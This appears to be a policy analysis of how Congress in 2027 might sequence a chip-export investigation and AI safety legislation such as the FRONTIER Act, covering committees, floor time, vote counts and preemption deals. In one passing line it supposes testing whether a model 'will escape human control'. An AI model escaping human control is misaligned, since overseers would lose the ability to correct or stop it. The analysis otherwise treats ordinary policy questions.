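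An AI bill has to get past more House committees. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, sit on Energy and Commerce, but the Science Committee oversees the standards institute that houses CAISI. The Speaker can send a bill to both committees, and either can hold it up unless the Speaker sets a deadline. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who wants to chair Science, has promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation", according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

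The two policies compete directly for money. In each chamber, one appropriations subcommittee divides a fixed sum among the Commerce Department, the FBI, NASA and others. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has been the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee. He wants both stronger export controls and mandatory evaluation of AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). If he becomes chairman, he could try to fund both.

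The new chairs may not be able to start on 3 January. The Senate first has to pass a resolution assigning committee seats, which usually takes days but took until 3 February in 2021. Unpassed bills also expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act and competing bills.

### Floor time and the defense bill

Senate floor time is the tightest constraint. If senators object to a bill, the majority leader has to file a motion to end debate, wait two days for the vote and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. Opponents can force him to do this both before the Senate takes up the bill and before it passes, so one contested bill can use up most of two weeks.

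An investigation needs almost none of that time. Chip legislation needs more, but Congress may have little of that legislation left to pass in 2027 if the defense bill becomes law this month with its three export control measures. Legislation on electricity prices could compete more strongly for the time. Chuck Schumer, the incoming majority leader, has said that protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centres will be among his priorities. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so leaders could reasonably respond to those voters with a bill on power prices and leave AI safety for later.

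A sponsor can avoid most of the wait by adding a measure to the defense bill. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one on water projects and one on forests. The chairman of the committee responsible for an addition normally has to agree to it, as Tim Scott of Senate Banking did for the chip bills. An AI law would need Cantwell's approval.

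The Armed Services committees usually write their versions of the annual defense bill in late spring or early summer, and Congress passes the final bill in December. Sponsors could add an AI law as late as the autumn, but they would have a much better chance if they had agreed on a text by June. If Congress drops the chip bills from this year's defense bill, they too will need a place in next year's, and the two policies will compete directly.

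### The Commerce Department as a bottleneck

Early in 2027 BIS will have to answer comments on the November rule while it reads licence applications from data centres facing the February deadline. If the defense bill passes, BIS will have to write rules on tracking chips as well. An AI law like the FRONTIER Act would give the department more rules to write, all within 180 days.

The two policies would mostly need different specialists, since an officer who counts servers in Malaysia can't test whether a model will escape human control. But they would share the Commerce Department's lawyers, the offices that hire staff and process their security clearances, and the Secretary, who will also be answering questions about Nvidia. Any estimate of the resulting delay would be a guess, but it would probably hurt the proposed AI security office more than BIS, which already has staff and can keep inspecting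 while it waits for more.

Congress could instead give the AI rules to an independent agency. Reuters reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat in November, campaigned for one. But setting up an agency takes time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after President Obama signed the law creating it, and took much longer to write its main rules.

Trahan chose Commerce so that responsibility for AI safety would be "out in the open where the public can see it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). She said so in September, before CBS News reported that the department's leaders had stalled cases against Nvidia. The allegations concern export enforcement and don't implicate CAISI, but the same Secretary would oversee the new office. If the inquiry leads Congress to take export controls away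 from him, giving him emergency powers over AI models in the same year would be odd.

### The dispute over an AI committee

Some Democrats think the existing committees are too slow or too scattered. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Van Hollen, to consider one. His letter says a select committee would "complement the work of our other relevant committees" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers that would help develop legislation. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, also favours a joint committee, mainly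 because of the danger that AI will automate AI research.

Schumer won the leadership vote 38–12 on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). His office had told Newsweek that he had spent months working with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, which suggests that the standing committees will keep the work on AI, at least at first.

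The effect of a new committee would depend on its powers. The House's select committee on China has uncovered a lot about chips, but it can't send a bill to the floor. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Senator Slotkin wants to copy, had that power and handled all atomic energy bills for both chambers. It had nine members from each chamber, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". This made legislating quicker, but critics came to see the committee as too close to the industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

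A joint AI committee with similar powers could deal with problems that no existing committee has full jurisdiction over. Distillation, for example, concerns both China policy and the duties of American developers. But if the committee also took over chip export controls, the same few people would have to choose between the two policies every week, which the present arrangement avoids. Cantwell and Warren would also have to give up authority they have only just gained.

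Congress could set up a select committee quickly. The House created its China committee in January 2023 and held the first hearing seven weeks later. The bigger danger is that other lawmakers would wait for a new select committee before acting. In 2023 Schumer ran a series of AI forums outside the normal committees, which produced a policy roadmap the following May but no comprehensive law. Hickok and Rotenberg, who work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, object to the forums because they were closed to the public, but the months they took are at least as good a reason to object. A select committee that held open hearings while Cantwell's committee kept drafting would avoid both problems.

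### The votes

*What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reported that by the morning after the election, Democrats had won at least 54 Senate seats and were on course for about 255 House seats. *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) listed Mississippi and Alaska as too close to call. In his letter, Hickenlooper counts Mississippi as a win and says the party could reach 56, so the total should be 55 or 56, depending on Alaska.

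| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | about 255 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 55 or 56 | 4 or 5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | about 255 | about 35 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 55 or 56 | 11 or 12 |

These figures are calculated as if every member votes and every Democrat votes yes, which is optimistic because Democrats are divided on the bill.

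The House should be able to pass an AI bill quickly. In September, 107 House Democrats, about half the caucus, asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). In the Senate, three Republicans, Josh Hawley, Katie Britt and James Lankford, have sponsored or cosponsored bills with mandatory AI rules. If all three voted for the same bill, Democrats would still need one or two more Republicans to end debate and eight or nine more to override a veto. Mike Rounds of South Dakota is another possible supporter. He and Senator Cantwell wrote to the White House urging a comprehensive approach to AI safety (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*), though the letter commits him to very little.

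Chip controls are much closer to the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, because almost nobody voted against them in the House or its committees this year. Congress overrode only one veto in President Trump's first term, on a defense bill that included a law setting up a national AI research programme. The House voted 322–87 and the Senate 81–13. Members who would never override a veto of an AI safety bill might do so to save a defense bill that contained one. But the congressional leaders who negotiate the defense bill know this too, and they often remove provisions that might provoke a veto.

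### What the two sides could trade

Trump has little reason to sign mandatory AI rules for their own sake. In September he called the danger a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The main thing Congress could offer him is preemption of state AI laws, which his administration has sought since 2025. But preemption without federal rules doesn't have the votes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

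A deal could combine the two, but Democrats have moved away from making a deal since winning the election. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws on catastrophic risk, which Roll Call reported made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates. Trahan's November revision leaves stronger state laws in place. That is better for California and New York but removes most of what the White House might want from the bill.

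Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which implies that she might accept it if the standard were strong. A plausible compromise would override each state requirement only once the matching federal requirement took effect, and would let the preemption expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. It is unclear whether Trump would sign such a bill, because it would give him a national standard later than he wants and only temporarily.

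The chip inquiry could affect these talks in either direction. In May 2019 Trump walked out of a meeting with Schumer and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi about infrastructure, saying he wouldn't work with Democrats while they investigated him, and the infrastructure plan stalled. That December the House impeached him one day and passed his trade agreement with Mexico and Canada the next, and he signed the agreement in January, during his Senate trial. So an investigation may not stop him from signing something he wants, but it gives him an easy excuse to refuse anything else, which would probably include an AI law without preemption.

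Pressure has also helped this year. The Business Times reported that anger over Huang's testimony led lawmakers to back the chip bills, and the administration issued the November rule as Congress was starting to ask about Megaspeed. But both examples concern chips. Evidence that Nvidia deceived Commerce would not persuade many Republicans to regulate OpenAI, though they might demand outside evaluators if evidence showed that Commerce had failed to police a favoured company.

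### Three sequences for 2027

The steps in this table are forecasts, and a crisis or a fight over government funding could upset any of them.

| Quarter | Investigation first | Legislation first | Both in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Committees reissue subpoenas and collect chip records | Sponsors reintroduce AI bills and House committees amend them | Banking and Foreign Affairs collect records while the other committees work on a bill |
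| April–June | Staff interview agents and match serial numbers | House passes a bill and Senate Commerce votes on its own | Investigators publish a first count and the House passes a bill |
| July–September | Committees report on the chips and hold their first AI hearings | Senators negotiate with the White House over state laws | Senators negotiate while appropriators fund BIS and CAISI |
| October–December | An AI bill reaches committee, too late for the defense bill | The defense bill carries an AI law and the chip inquiry begins | The defense bill carries an AI law and investigators finish their report |

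#### Investigation first

This order suits someone who thinks that people will lose or destroy the evidence, or that Congress should find out what went wrong at Commerce before giving it new powers. Its main drawback is that the defense bill comes only once a year. If a few months' delay makes an AI law miss the December 2027 bill, the next one is in December 2028. Under the FRONTIER Act's 180-day schedule, companies would then start sending incident reports in mid-2029 instead of mid-2028. Another bill could carry the law sooner, but 2028 is a presidential election year, so members will have less time and less interest in compromise.

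Officials would learn less about any accidents during that extra year, and if someone stole a model's weights, nobody could get them back. State laws and voluntary disclosure would cover part of the gap.

If the committees have held more hearings with Huang or Lutnick by the end of March but still don't have serial numbers from Nvidia and the main server makers, the inquiry is using up the year without getting closer to a count.

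#### Legislation first

Congress would have all of 2027 to find five Republican senators and settle the argument over state laws. If Congress delayed action on enforcement in the meantime, BIS and the Justice Department would still pursue smugglers. But nobody outside the administration would be checking whether BIS enforced the February deadline, and the Commerce staff who saw cases stall would be leaving and forgetting details. Prosecutors generally have five years to charge an export crime, so the time to charge sales made in late 2023 runs out in late 2028.

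Chips that reach China during the delay will stay there, and deleted messages may be impossible to recover. The committees could limit the loss of messages with little effort if they renew their record-preservation demands in January, even if they don't plan to read anything until the autumn.

The plan would be failing if, at the end of June, the bill still lacked 60 likely Senate votes or the White House had not said what kind of preemption it would accept. By then the defense committees would be finishing their drafts. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Hawley and Blumenthal pressing leaders for a vote on their bill in September 2026. They didn't get one, even at the height of public alarm about AI.

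#### Both in parallel

Congress can work on both without inherently delaying either, and the division of work among committees makes this practical. Delays would come from the people and schedule that both efforts share. Schumer might put off deciding which bill gets floor time, or Commerce's lawyers might spend the spring answering subpoenas instead of finishing the November rule. Requesting specific records rather than every email about Nvidia would reduce the lawyers' workload.

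A bad deal with the White House would be the hardest mistake to reverse. A White House facing an embarrassing inquiry might offer to sign an AI law if the committees went easy on Lutnick, or if the law immediately preempted state rules. Restoring those rules would take another act of Congress, probably over a president's objection. Such a deal would be harder to arrange if the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees kept the inquiry while Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce handled the negotiations.

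A drop in BIS's overseas inspections or a growing backlog of unread licence applications would be an early warning, because it would mean Congress's questions were taking staff away from enforcement. Another would be a delay past June in both the chip count and the AI bill.

On timing alone, the parallel sequence looks best, though this is a judgement and assumes the chip bills become law this month. If they don't, the House could pass them again early in 2027, when the hearings will still be recent and most members will already have voted for them. The Senate would then spend some floor time on them in the spring, but an AI bill is unlikely to be ready for the floor by then.
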